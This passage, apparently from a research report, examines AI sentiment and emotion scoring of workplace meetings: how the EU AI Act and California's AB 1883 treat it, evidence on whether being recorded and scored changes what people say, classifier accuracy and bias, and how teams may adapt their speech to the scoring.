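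It is unclear whether a sentiment score describes an emotional state. A dashboard that labels Chloe as frustrated plainly describes one. If the software only marks her sentence about the supplier as negative, her employer can argue that the score describes the sentence, and that she may have felt cheerful when she said it. That argument is weaker if the software averages a month of her remarks and presents the result as her mood. A single score for the whole team is safer for the employer because the law refers to an individual's emotional state, though the software may have inferred individual states to produce it.

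Employers may still use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", a phrase the law doesn't define. This exception could turn out to be much broader than the European one. The law has no medical exception. A further exemption covers work on aircraft, defence, space and national security, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or a binding federal contract. As in Europe, an employee's agreement makes no difference.

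The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't define what counts as one. If each person's score at each meeting were a violation, 50 weekly meetings of Ana's four-person team would produce 200 violations and up to $100,000 in penalties. If the whole practice counted as one violation, the penalty would be at most $500, which is negligible for most companies. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also ask a court to stop the practice and award punitive damages.

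Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, although California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) describes the bill as letting them sue. The enacted text still mentions an employee recovering a penalty but doesn't set out how they could bring a case. An earlier version would also have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer people's religious beliefs or disabilities, according to the summaries of earlier versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026).

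### Four tools under both laws

The two laws give different answers for some of the tools an employer might consider.

| Tool | EU ban (employees and students) | AB 1883 (employees only) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score from a transcript | Outside, if it uses only the words | Probably inside if it reports a person's mood; uncertain if it only labels remarks |
| Stress score from the voice | Inside, apart from narrow medical or safety uses | Inside, unless the employer uses it to ensure safety |
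| Engagement score from the face | Inside if it infers interest or boredom | Probably inside if it infers interest or boredom |
| Weekly mood survey | Outside | Outside if people rate themselves; possibly inside if AI infers their mood from written comments |

Suppliers are unlikely to succeed in Europe by arguing that stress is a physical state, like tiredness, because the Commission specifically rejects general stress monitoring. Californian courts would have to decide for themselves. It can also be unclear whether an engagement score infers emotion. Software that only records whether someone is looking at the screen does not, but a company that calls the result "engagement" is claiming to know more than where the person was looking.

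The laws differ most on scoring transcripts. Ana's company could score Chloe's words in Munich without breaking the AI Act's ban, although it would still need a lawful ground under data protection law. The same dashboard might be illegal if the team worked in San Francisco.

The survey is the safest choice under both laws because people decide for themselves what to report. It can still put pressure on them, because in a team of four it is fairly easy to guess who gave an anonymous answer.

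### What a ban would cost

A ban takes tools away from people who might benefit from them. Someone close to burnout may not recognise it, or may be afraid to tell a manager, and software could in principle detect it first. The European guidelines rule this out at work even for an employee who wants it. Supporters of a ban reply that an employer can ask people how they are, offer confidential counselling and reduce their workload without knowing anyone's stress score. That reply is weaker for someone who works alone and has nobody checking on them.

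Dev's wish to know how he comes across is easier to accommodate. The Commission's allowance for personal training might cover him in Europe if nobody else sees the results. AB 1883 has no such allowance, but it restricts employers, so it would not stop him from buying an app to analyse recordings of his own voice.

Employers also complain about losing other tools. The California Farm Bureau described AB 1883 as severely restraining technology for monitoring productivity and access to worksites. That description seems inconsistent with the enacted text, which restricts those tools only if they use AI to infer emotions or collect neural data.

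A more serious problem is that the ban's boundaries are unclear. In Europe, an employer may count an employee's smiles but may not use AI to infer from them that she is unhappy, though a manager who sees the count can draw that conclusion unaided. Software may detect tiredness but not boredom, although either can make a person yawn. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that it is unsettled whether a mood counts as an emotion. Every law has unclear cases, and a ban can be worthwhile if it deals with the clear ones, such as a monthly anxiety score for each employee. But small employers and schools will struggle with the unclear ones, and some will either avoid harmless tools or trust whatever the supplier tells them.

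The distinction between words and voices needs a better defence than that, because it leaves a whole class of products out of the ban. One defence is that people have less control over their voices than over their words, so analysing voices intrudes more on their privacy. The other arguments for a ban apply to both. Chloe depends on Ana just as much when the software scores her words, and a wrong or misleading score can harm her just as much whichever data it came from.

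Critics therefore predict that a ban on biometric inference will push suppliers towards scoring text. A company that wants to know who is unhappy can switch off the voice analysis and score the transcript instead. This would still help people who want to keep their feelings private, since text reveals less than voice, but it wouldn't help someone like Chloe, whose low score came entirely from what she said.

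Legislators could close the gap by banning employers from inferring an individual's emotions from any source, which is roughly what California's wording does. However, a wider ban would also cover more ordinary software. An employer that asks AI to sort the written comments in a staff survey might have to make sure the AI summarises the complaints without reporting which employees seem angry. That restriction seems tolerable, since the employer can still learn what people are complaining about.

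## Whether being recorded and scored changes what people say

Chloe's score of -0.67 does little harm if she shrugs it off and still warns her colleagues about the next supplier, but much more if she keeps that warning to herself. Researchers use the term reactivity for changes in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed or measured. Many of the professionals Cardon and colleagues interviewed expected recording to make people less candid, but people don't always predict their own behaviour well.

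Several things about a scored meeting could change how people talk, including the video call, the permanent record, the software's scores and the manager who reads them. Few studies separate their effects. The experiments closest to a scored team meeting combine a video call, a group task and a monitor that supposedly evaluates the conversation as it happens.

### Brainstorming under an AI monitor

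*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind with students at a US university. In Study 2, 157 students joined Zoom and worked in groups to think of as many themes for a theme park as they could. The researchers told some that an AI would monitor and evaluate their interactions and written answers in real time, and told the others that a research assistant would. The "AI Technology Feed" that appeared in the call was only a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, each group received a message saying it was not coming up with enough ideas.

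Each student then chose one part of the park, such as the thrill rides, and had five minutes to list attractions for it alone. Students monitored by AI listed 6.07 attractions on average, about 27% fewer than the 8.37 listed by students monitored by a human. The difference is 0.52 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. A randomly chosen student with the human monitor would have a longer list than a randomly chosen student with the AI monitor roughly 64% of the time.

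The students could also comment on the study. Of the 81 with the AI monitor, 25 criticised the monitoring, compared with five of the 76 with the human monitor. One complained that the AI monitor went off when people were just trying to think.

The two conditions differed in more than the monitor's identity. The research assistant came into the room to deliver the message aloud, while the AI account stayed throughout and sent its message in writing. Study 3, with 117 students, removed these differences by having both monitors appear as a named Zoom feed without video, stay for the whole task and send the message in writing. The AI group still listed fewer attractions, 6.18 against 7.74, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from a trivial 0.06 to a large 0.80.

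Students in Study 3 also rated how much autonomy they felt they had, averaging 3.91 on a seven-point scale in the AI group and 4.61 in the human group. This difference helped explain the complaints about the AI, but not the shorter lists. Schlund and Zitek had expected students to hold back ideas as a form of resistance, but now suggest that the AI may instead have made people uneasy or broken their concentration. Asking for consent might help if people hold back because they resent a monitor they never chose, but a monitor that distracts people would also distract someone who had happily agreed to it.

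### What the experiments leave out

Neither experiment included an unmonitored group, so the results show how AI and human monitoring differ from each other, but not how either differs from no monitoring. The Study 2 results fit at least three possibilities. If unmonitored students would have listed 8.4 attractions, the AI monitor reduced the number by about two and the human monitor had no effect. If they would have listed only 6.1, the AI monitor had no effect and the human monitor increased the number. If they would have listed ten, both monitors reduced it.

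The researchers also counted only what students wrote alone, after the group conversation had ended. A student who listed fewer rides may have talked just as freely to the group, or may have hardly spoken. Nobody rated the quality of the ideas. The students had also just received a rebuke, whereas most notetakers deliver their scores after the call. The experiments show that people can behave differently when they believe software, rather than a person, is evaluating a group task, but they are much weaker evidence that Chloe would keep quiet about a supplier.

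Study 4 asked what happens when the purpose of the monitoring changes. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 US adults to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person did the analysis, and the company used it either to evaluate performance or to give developmental feedback. These were the average answers on seven-point scales:

| Who analyses the calls, and why | Felt autonomy | Intention to quit |
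|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, to evaluate | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Person, to evaluate | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Algorithm, to develop | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Person, to develop | 3.03 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than who did the analysis. Among people monitored by an algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points. Keeping the evaluation but replacing the algorithm with a person lowered it by only 0.28 points, which could easily be chance. People being evaluated felt clearly less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person, but this difference was no longer clear when the purpose was development.

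Even in the developmental conditions, participants on average rated their autonomy below the middle of the scale and their intention to quit above it. Study 4 also had no unmonitored group, so some of this may reflect what people think of telephone sales. The participants were only imagining the job, so they could not lose it, and they had only a short description of what the company would do with the results.

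### When people would rather have software watch them

Other experiments seem to suggest the opposite. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people were more willing to accept tracking at work by software alone than by a human. They expected less negative judgement from software, and therefore more freedom to act as they liked. They also expected to feel more motivated by the work itself. The preference held when the researchers varied the stated purpose of the tracking, the person's relationship to the human tracker and the kind of behaviour tracked.

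Raveendhran and Fast connect this to earlier research on what people will disclose. In one study of clinical interviews, people revealed more sensitive information when they believed the on-screen interviewer was automated. A review of surveys also found that people disclosed more to a computer than to an in-person interviewer. Software may therefore make some people more candid if no human will see the result.

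Schlund and Zitek explain the conflict mainly by differences in purpose. They describe the earlier experiments as closer to development, where someone who gets a misleading result can ignore it. In an evaluation, the person may have to live with the error. This fits Study 4 but is probably not the whole explanation, because Raveendhran and Fast found that the stated purpose did not remove the preference for software.

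The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Raveendhran and Fast asked whether people would accept tracking, while the students in Studies 2 and 3 were already being monitored and had been told to do better. Someone might choose software over a supervisor in advance and still find its criticism irritating. People may also worry that a human will think badly of them, but that an algorithm will miss the context that would excuse them.

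A scored team meeting can raise both worries. Software labels Chloe's warning as negative without understanding why she gave it, and then Ana reads the label. The preference for software depends on having no human observer, so it applies here only if Chloe alone can see her results. Raveendhran and Fast note that many workplace systems combine people and technology, and that researchers have paid too little attention to who views the data. On this evidence, Dev might speak more freely if he alone could open his score than if Ana could open it too.

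### Electronic monitoring in general

There is far more research on electronic monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse what workers do. Unlike the student experiments, much of it compares monitored people with unmonitored ones. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 separate groups of participants. It expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

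| Outcome | Groups studied | Correlation with monitoring | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | -0.10 | -0.16 to -0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | -0.01 | -0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour means deliberately breaking an employer's rules or working against its aims, for example by wasting its resources or humiliating colleagues.

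These effects are small. If equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored people were divided into a more satisfied half and a less satisfied half, a correlation of -0.10 would mean that about 45 of every 100 monitored people were in the more satisfied half, compared with 55 of every 100 unmonitored people. The gap for stress is about as large, with monitored people more stressed. There is practically no gap for performance, so employers who introduced monitoring to raise output have gained little. Siegel and colleagues argue that a small effect can still matter to people who work under monitoring for hours a day over many years.

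The results also varied widely around the averages. The true correlation with stress differed enough between groups that, in a new workplace, it could plausibly lie anywhere from about -0.2 to 0.4. Monitoring might make one team slightly calmer and another considerably more stressed, and Ana could not predict which from the overall average of 0.11.

It is also hard to tell how much of the stress comes from the monitoring. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies but zero in laboratory studies. Laboratory tasks may be too short and unimportant to worry anyone; in one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But most field studies only compared monitored workers with others, or asked workers how closely their employer monitored them, and jobs with heavy monitoring may be more stressful for other reasons. The result for counterproductive behaviour has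 a similar problem, since an employer may monitor people more closely because they already break the rules.

The correlation with stress was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave people feedback and -0.02 when it gave none. A sentiment score is a form of feedback, so showing people their scores might add to their stress. However, the difference may be due more to the setting than to the feedback, because all 11 groups without feedback were in laboratories, while three of the four groups with feedback were in real workplaces.

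Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) reached similar conclusions from 73 groups with 17,512 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*. They published a later version in a journal as *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023). The two teams reviewed much the same field, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In the 2020 figures, monitoring correlated with stress at 0.19 overall. The correlation was 0.15 when the stated purpose was to appraise people, 0.16 when it was to keep records or ensure safety, and 0.19 when no purpose was stated. None of the studies of developmental monitoring measured stress.

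Ravid and colleagues also compared different ways of monitoring. People had better attitudes when the employer was open about the monitoring (a correlation of 0.24) and when they had some control over how and when they were monitored (also 0.24). More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (-0.17) and worse performance (-0.22). These findings are a good reason to give people proper notice and a real choice, although most of them concern how people felt, not what they did. Only two of the studies compared monitoring that was more specific to individuals with monitoring that was less so. That is too few to analyse, so they cannot show whether Ana's team would mind a single team score less than four personal ones.

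### How little of this research concerns conversation

Most of the studies that Siegel and colleagues reviewed took place in call centres or laboratories, and half date from 2009 or earlier. Call-centre staff talk for a living, but their work is highly standardised, and they talk to customers. An agent who sounds more polite because a supervisor might be listening is doing what the employer wants, but in a team meeting the employer usually needs people to say unscripted things.

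The closest measure in these reviews is contextual performance, which means helpful work outside a person's formal duties. Chloe's offer to ring the supplier would probably count. Across nine groups in the 2020 review, monitoring had almost no relationship with contextual performance (-0.01), although the plausible range ran from -0.12 to 0.11. This gives some support to the view that fears about monitoring are exaggerated, but colleagues can keep covering one another's shifts while becoming more careful about what they say in front of a microphone.

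Ravid and colleagues class the monitoring of thoughts, feelings and bodily signals as the most invasive kind, and found few studies of it. The small average effects therefore come mainly from studies of software that counts keystrokes, calls or finished tasks. Contributing to a discussion tends to reveal more about a person than typing quickly does. Scoring a team's conversation could have a larger effect than these averages, or a smaller one if people soon stop thinking about the scoring.

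### Who talks in recorded meetings

Companies that make notetakers have recordings of real meetings, and one of them, Read AI, has published results. In *Power Dynamics in Meetings*, a report written for the company, Hinds, who studies organisational behaviour, analysed 159,870 virtual and hybrid meetings that its software had captured over 60 days in more than 30 industries. The software guessed each person's gender from their first name, and Hinds used people's own job titles to divide them into managers and others.

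Hinds found that women spoke about 9% more than men, after adjusting for how many of each were present. In an hour-long meeting of five women and five men with no silences, the women would speak for about 31 minutes in total and the men for about 29. Managers spoke only about 3% more than other staff. Earlier research had found that men and senior people tend to dominate discussions, so Hinds suggests that people share the time more evenly when they know that software is capturing their words. This would be a helpful form of reactivity, and the idea is reasonable, since people who can see that they have talked for half the meeting may well stop.

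The data cannot test it, however, because Read AI captured every meeting in the study. The only comparison is with older studies of other people in other settings, such as faculty meetings and scientific conferences. Companies that buy this software may already run fairer meetings. Hinds acknowledges this possibility in the report, and says more directly in Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work* that nobody knows what the same meetings would have looked like without the AI.

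Read AI's press release, *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026), omits this caution. It presents AI as the cause of the result and describes the technology as redistributing power for the better. Read AI sells the software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Some of Hinds's other results fit the theory less well. In hybrid meetings, people in the conference room spoke more than five times as much as people who joined remotely. Hinds suggests that those in the room had no visible reminder of the AI and returned to their old habits. But this lets the theory explain both equal and unequal meetings, and it is hard to think of a result that would count against it. People in the room may simply have found it easier to interrupt. Women were also 19% more likely than men to spend time muted with their cameras off, which may mean that some of them did not feel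 encouraged to take part.

Speaking time is also a poor guide to candour. If Chloe replaced her warning about the supplier with a cheerful account of the new login page, she would talk for just as long, so Hinds's figures would stay the same even though the team would miss the warning.

### Where the 84% figure comes from

Articles about AI notetakers often cite surveys as evidence that people censor themselves. *Are You Recording This?*, by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, states that 84% of professionals filter their comments or talk differently when they know an AI tool is recording them, but it gives no source for the figure.

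It probably comes from Fellow's *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* (2025), which reports the same percentage for almost the same behaviour. Fellow makes a notetaker and promotes it as the secure choice, so it benefits if people worry about other companies' products. The report does not give the sample size or the wording of the question. The 84% refers to "users" in the summary but to all respondents in the main text. Only 75% of respondents used a notetaker, so 84% of users would be 63% of all respondents.

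The respondents were not typical workers either. About 41% worked in information technology and 31% in operations, departments that Fellow notes are responsible for security and compliance. People in these jobs have more reason than most to watch what they say near a recorder. The respondents were also unusually heavy users of AI notetakers. By comparison, 19% of the 1,000 full-time professionals surveyed by Software Finder used AI to take meeting notes, and only a third of the workers in the survey that KEYT published had ever noticed a notetaker in a meeting.

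Even a perfect survey would not settle what its answers mean. Someone who changes what they say might be leaving out a joke about a client, repeating a deadline clearly so that it reaches the summary, or hiding that a project is in trouble. Fellow interprets its result as a sign that teams are becoming more thoughtful, while Korn Ferry treats the same percentage as a sign that recording stifles conversation. The percentage supports neither interpretation over the other. It makes it hard to believe that nobody adjusts what they say, but it doesn't measure how much a team loses when people do.

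One Korn Ferry consultant describes people who stay in "presentation mode" because they are thinking about who will read the transcript. The same consultant mentions a board member who, because of privacy concerns, asked for the recording to be paused before reading out a statement. Executives worry most about losing spontaneous thought and the willingness to challenge ideas. These accounts are plausible and come from people who attend a lot of meetings, but people tend to remember a meeting where someone asked to stop the recording better than the many where nobody did.

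*Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (Harrison and Macchiarella, 2026) mentions qualitative studies that suggest a "chilling" effect, but does not name them. Much of the research it does describe is about video calls in general. In one experiment, seeing their own image made people more self-conscious and less satisfied with how they had handled a difficult conversation. That could happen on an unrecorded call too, so switching off the notetaker would not solve it. The paper also suggests that people speaking a foreign language may say less when a recording will preserve their mistakes. This deserves a proper test, because a team could lose contributions from the same few members every week.

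### A large study that expected little reactivity

People who doubt that measurement changes meetings much can cite research at Microsoft. In *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness*, Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) collected about 15,000 ratings from Microsoft and five other large organisations. After randomly chosen online meetings, the software prompted people to rate how effective the meeting had been and how included they had felt. The researchers linked the ratings to technical data, such as the meeting's length and who had used video. They estimated whether someone had taken part in the conversation by counting the audio packets that person's computer sent, without recording any words.

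They considered whether the measurement had changed people's behaviour or ratings. They could not rule it out, but gave several reasons to doubt it. Most of those reasons depend on features of the study that a scored team meeting lacks:

| Reason to expect little reactivity | Would it apply to a scored team meeting? |
|---|---|
| In a separate email survey, promising anonymity did not change people's ratings | Not if the scores carry names |
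| Apart from an introduction and the surveys, people saw no sign of the measurement | Not if the organiser tells people properly |
| The survey followed only 10% of meetings, with at least a week between surveys for each person | Not if the software scores every meeting |
| Neither participants nor their managers saw results during the study | Not if there is a dashboard |
| Ratings leaned towards the top, as they do on websites where people don't expect researchers to be watching | There is no equivalent, because nobody rates the meeting |
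| People may have got used to the study over four months | Possibly |

These reasons seem sound for the study itself. They also suggest ways to make measurement less noticeable, some of which conflict with consent. An organiser could reduce reactivity by using software with no visible bot, such as Granola, but people would then speak freely only because they didn't know about the software. Keeping the results from managers would be fairer, because everyone could still be told about the software.

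The anonymity test is also limited because it compared survey answers under two different privacy statements and did not examine behaviour in meetings. People may have ignored the promise of anonymity or not believed it. Some participants in the wider project wanted to know how the organisation would use their answers, which Hosseinkashi and colleagues connect to common worries about workplace surveillance.

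The Waninger case suggests that getting used to a recording is the reason most likely to carry over. But a tool that only records is easier to forget than one that sends everybody a score afterwards. If Chloe sees -0.67 every Monday, she is reminded that the software is scoring what she says. Ravid and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether people become more or less sensitive to monitoring over time.

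### What a direct test would need

A better experiment would randomly assign real teams to meet with no recording, with only a transcript, or with a transcript and scores that their manager could see. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of recording, and comparing the last two would show what scoring adds. The experiment would have to run for at least a couple of months so that people had time to get used to the software.

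It is hard to find out what people say when nobody records them. The researchers could not compare transcripts, because the unrecorded teams would have none, and recording those teams secretly would break consent rules. They could instead give one member of each team a piece of bad news that counts against the plan everyone else prefers, such as a doubt about a supplier. Afterwards they could ask all the members privately whether they had heard it, and check whether the team's decision took it into account. This would measure whether teams hear and consider warnings, which matters more to them than how long each person talks.

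A study would need many teams to detect whether recording makes people less likely to share bad news. If bad news comes out in 80% of unrecorded meetings and 70% of recorded ones, researchers would need roughly 300 teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one meeting per team. A company with 40 teams that recorded half of them would expect bad news to come out in 16 of the 20 unrecorded meetings and 14 of the 20 recorded ones. Its managers would probably conclude that recording had made no difference, even though two more teams had gone ahead without information they needed.

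## What a sentiment score measures, and what changes when people adapt to it

If a company can't tell from its decisions whether recording has stopped people from raising bad news, it might turn to the sentiment scores instead. The scores could mislead the company because the software may mislabel what people say, and because people may change what they say when they are being scored. Better software would fix only the mislabelling.

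### Fifty statements from a student meeting

Herrmann and Klünder tested their tool on an online meeting of six computer science students at Leibniz University Hannover in January 2021. The students agreed in writing, and a bot recorded each voice on its own track for 33 minutes. To train the software, a researcher transcribed this meeting and an older one by hand and labelled all 712 statements as positive, neutral or negative.

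The software then transcribed and labelled ten minutes of the recording by itself. It found 140 statements, many of them garbled, so the researchers chose the 50 it had transcribed best and labelled those by hand. The software's labels matched theirs for 44 of the 50, or 88%.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The human labelled 45 of the 50 statements neutral and the other five positive, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 90%. The ten minutes also came from a meeting used to train the software. And because the human labelled no statements negative, the test could not show whether the software would recognise a warning like Chloe's.

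The 2022 version, described in *SEnti-Analyzer*, takes the middle of its four classifiers' answers and leans towards neutral when they are split, so that managers get fewer false alarms. It matched the human on 45 of the same 50 statements, as many as always answering "neutral" would have matched. On 8,622 written statements from Stack Overflow and GitHub, two websites for programmers, it agreed with 73.3% of other researchers' labels. It scored 79.8% on Stack Overflow, compared with 79.4% for always answering "neutral". But on GitHub, where only 42.4% of the statements were neutral, it scored 72.0%, so it does detect tone in writing.

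Its main weakness is that it misses negative statements. In a sample of 96 statements split evenly between the three labels, it found only 14 of the 32 negative ones, though every statement it labelled negative was also negative in the original labels. A manager could take its negative labels fairly seriously but could not assume that a lack of them meant nothing negative was said. The researchers advise companies not to use the tool yet, mainly because of transcription errors. The German speech model got about 15 words in every 100 wrong.

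### People disagree about the labels too

Better transcription would not settle which label is right. The researchers also had labels from 94 people with computing experience for the same 96 statements. The typical label from these people matched the original label for 60 statements, and the software's label matched the original for 62, so the software did about as well as the people. All three labels agreed for only 46 statements. *SEnti-Analyzer* leaves open whether such a tool should predict the labels in a dataset, the view of a typical developer or the reaction of the team using it.

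The same person may also label a statement differently at different times. In *Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects*, Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked 81 students working in teams to label the same 30 written statements on four occasions. Their labels were only moderately stable, and most changes involved ambiguous statements. Students who were generally in a better mood labelled slightly more statements as positive. The statements were harder to judge because they came without context, but software that scores each remark separately also lacks context.

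When someone says little, one debatable label can change their score a lot. If the software had labelled one of Chloe's two warnings as neutral, her score would have been -0.33 instead of -0.67.

### Whether the labels match a team's mood

*Meetings and Mood* tested whether such labels are related to how a team feels. The researchers used video recordings of student teams' first project meetings from 2012 and 2013. After discarding incomplete transcripts, they had 21 teams with 102 students. People had transcribed the meetings by hand, so there were no speech recognition errors. The students had rated their own mood before and after the meeting. Software then labelled the statements, an average of 742 per meeting. About 20.4% were positive and only 0.9% were negative, or six or seven in 40 minutes.

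The researchers found no clear relationship between these percentages and the team's mood afterwards. Teams that arrived in a better mood made more positive statements (a correlation of 0.47), but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of relationships tested. With only 21 teams, the study was likely to detect only correlations of about 0.6 or stronger, so a modest link with mood could still exist.

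Teams that made more negative statements also reported less conflict, both personal (-0.44) and about the work (-0.53). Neither result was significant after the same correction, though one came close. Teams that made more positive statements also reported less conflict about the work. The researchers suggest that whether people raise a problem may matter more than how they raise it. If so, a fall in negative remarks may be a bad sign, even if a manager welcomes it, because people may be raising fewer problems.

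The 0.9% figure is hard to interpret. In the 2021 study, a human labelled 11.7% of the statements from two student meetings as negative. The teams filmed in 2012 and 2013 may have been more polite because they had only just formed and were on camera. But the classifier may also have missed most of the criticism, since it was trained on chat messages and was only 63% accurate on them.

### How people look, sound and feel

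The claims made for emotion recognition are bolder than those made for text scoring, and one study has checked them against employees' own accounts. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, followed 15 people at a technology company for one working day. Software analysed their faces while they worked at a computer, and every 30 minutes they recorded how they felt in a diary. Across 215 comparisons, the software's reading matched the diary on whether the feeling was positive, neutral or negative 35.4% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would be right 33.3% of the time.

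Some of the errors had simple explanations. The software labelled one person's yawns as surprise. Another person was short, sat far from the screen and looked up at it all day, which made them appear angry. A third kept glancing at people walking past, which the software may have classified as contempt.

Agreement rose to 58.6% when the researchers looked for unusual spikes in emotion and added information about the person's work, such as how much they were typing. Part of the gain came from a rule that counted people as positive if they looked negative or neutral while typing busily. The researchers based this rule partly on interviews with the participants and tested it on the same 15 people, so it might work less well on others.

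Voices present a similar problem. Most software that infers feelings from speech learns from labels that outside observers gave to recordings. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether such software could predict what speakers said they felt after an unscripted monologue. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the software scored about 0.3 for how positive or negative people felt and about 0 for how calm or excited they felt. It scored 0.6 to 0.8 when the subject mattered a great deal to the speaker and close to 0 when the subject mattered little. Much of what a team says about login pages and deadlines probably matters little to the speaker.

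Even software that receives the audio may rely mostly on the words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) played audio language models sentences with neutral words and an emotional tone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the emotion from the sound alone 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No model scored above 22.7% on laughter, sighs and other wordless sounds.

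Newer models may do better, but it is hard to test them on meetings. Xiang, Neerincx and Tan (2026), in *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition*, used recordings from AMI, a collection of about 140 four-person meetings. The collection has no emotion labels, so they used another model to add them, and most of the labels were neutral. A test on such meetings can therefore have the same problem as the Hannover test, where always answering "neutral" got a high score.

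### Whose remarks the software misreads

Errors do more damage if they mostly affect the same people. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Half of the tweets had many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and only African American annotators who speak it decided the labels for those. Among tweets that were not angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, detected anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. Swearing affected the models' labels more than it affected the AAVE-speaking annotators' labels.

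At those rates, if two colleagues each made 40 remarks without anger, the software would mark ten of one colleague's remarks as angry and 24 of the other's. The rates in a real meeting could be quite different, since the tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and people don't talk to their manager the way they write on Twitter. Also, only three annotators spoke the variety. But transcription could widen the gap. Dorn and colleagues cite research showing that Zoom's captions are also less accurate for speakers of the variety.

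Differences in accuracy between women and men are less predictable. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) reports that the gap varies between speech models, and that a model that narrows it in one language can widen it in another. Giving a model the transcript as well as the audio often made it more accurate overall, but did not reliably reduce the gap. A supplier's overall accuracy figure therefore doesn't show whether the software works equally well for everyone in a team.

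### Four ways to adapt

People who know that software is scoring their remarks can adapt in several ways, though there is little direct evidence of how often they do so in team meetings.

The simplest way to adapt is to withhold criticism. Teams rely on psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody will punish or embarrass a member for speaking up. If Chloe's score drops whenever she gives a warning, she may reasonably conclude that warnings count against her, even if Ana has never said so. Ben and Dev may draw the same conclusion from watching what happens to her.

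People may also respond with surface acting, which is showing an emotion they do not feel because the job seems to require it. Roemmich and colleagues describe emotion-inferring software as a tool that employers can use to enforce such displays, such as a smile from someone who is upset. They warn that this can harm workers psychologically and that the burden differs by gender and race. If the software mistakes someone's ordinary speech for anger, that person would have to act more than a colleague to get the same score.

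Some tools encourage people to change the emotions they show. Huang and Bloodsworth (2026), in *EGI*, present software that analyses the words and intonation of people running meetings and prompts them, as they speak, to express fewer negative emotions. In simulated meetings, it made users more aware of their emotions. A calmer chair may well help a meeting, but a chair can sound calmer without feeling calmer.

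The software can also miss emotions that people hide through surface acting. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that language models were consistently worse at identifying hidden emotions than apparent ones. On material in Chinese, GPT-5 scored 66.9 for apparent emotions and 57.6 for hidden ones. In English, no model scored above 38.3 for hidden emotions. In one workplace scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying how to improve it, and the colleague asks for specific suggestions. Most models interpreted the request as a sign of hurt and missed the colleague's restrained annoyance.

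Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect some people to tailor their speech to AI summaries, much as website owners tailor pages to search engines. They might speak early, repeat short statements and use phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the summary's headings. Evron and Schneier cite research in which summarising models gave too much weight to the beginning of a text, but they do not measure how often people use these tricks in meetings or how well they work. Barry quotes a software executive who says workers learn to use keywords so that the summary will include them.

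Chloe could treat her sentiment score the same way. She could replace a warning that the team has no backup with "I'd love to have a second supplier ready", which a classifier would probably label positive. Ana, Ben and Dev might understand her, but a manager who reads only the summary might not realise that the first supplier is in trouble.

Finally, people can move candid remarks to a private chat, or to the corridor after the meeting. Some colleagues still hear the criticism, but new and remote colleagues are the most likely to miss it. The team may also approve a plan in the meeting that half its members have already rejected elsewhere, and the transcript will show no disagreement.

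### One hundred remarks

Suppose a team makes 100 remarks in a meeting and 20 of them are negative. A classifier catches 70% of the negative remarks, which is 14, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 80, which is 8. It reports 22 negative remarks, or 22%.

Once the team learns about the scoring, its members stop making half of their negative remarks. That leaves 90 remarks, of which 10, or 11.1%, are negative. The classifier catches seven of these and wrongly flags eight of the other 80, so it reports 15 of the 90 remarks, or 16.7%, as negative. The dashboard shows a clear improvement, although the team members feel no better than before.

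Several other changes would also lower the reported figure:

| What changes | Total remarks | Actually negative | Reported as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| People keep ten criticisms to themselves | 90 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| People move ten criticisms to a private chat | 90 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| The team solves some problems and has ten fewer criticisms to make | 90 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
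| People reword ten criticisms to sound neutral | 100 | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| People add ten cheerful remarks | 110 | 18.2% | 20.9% |

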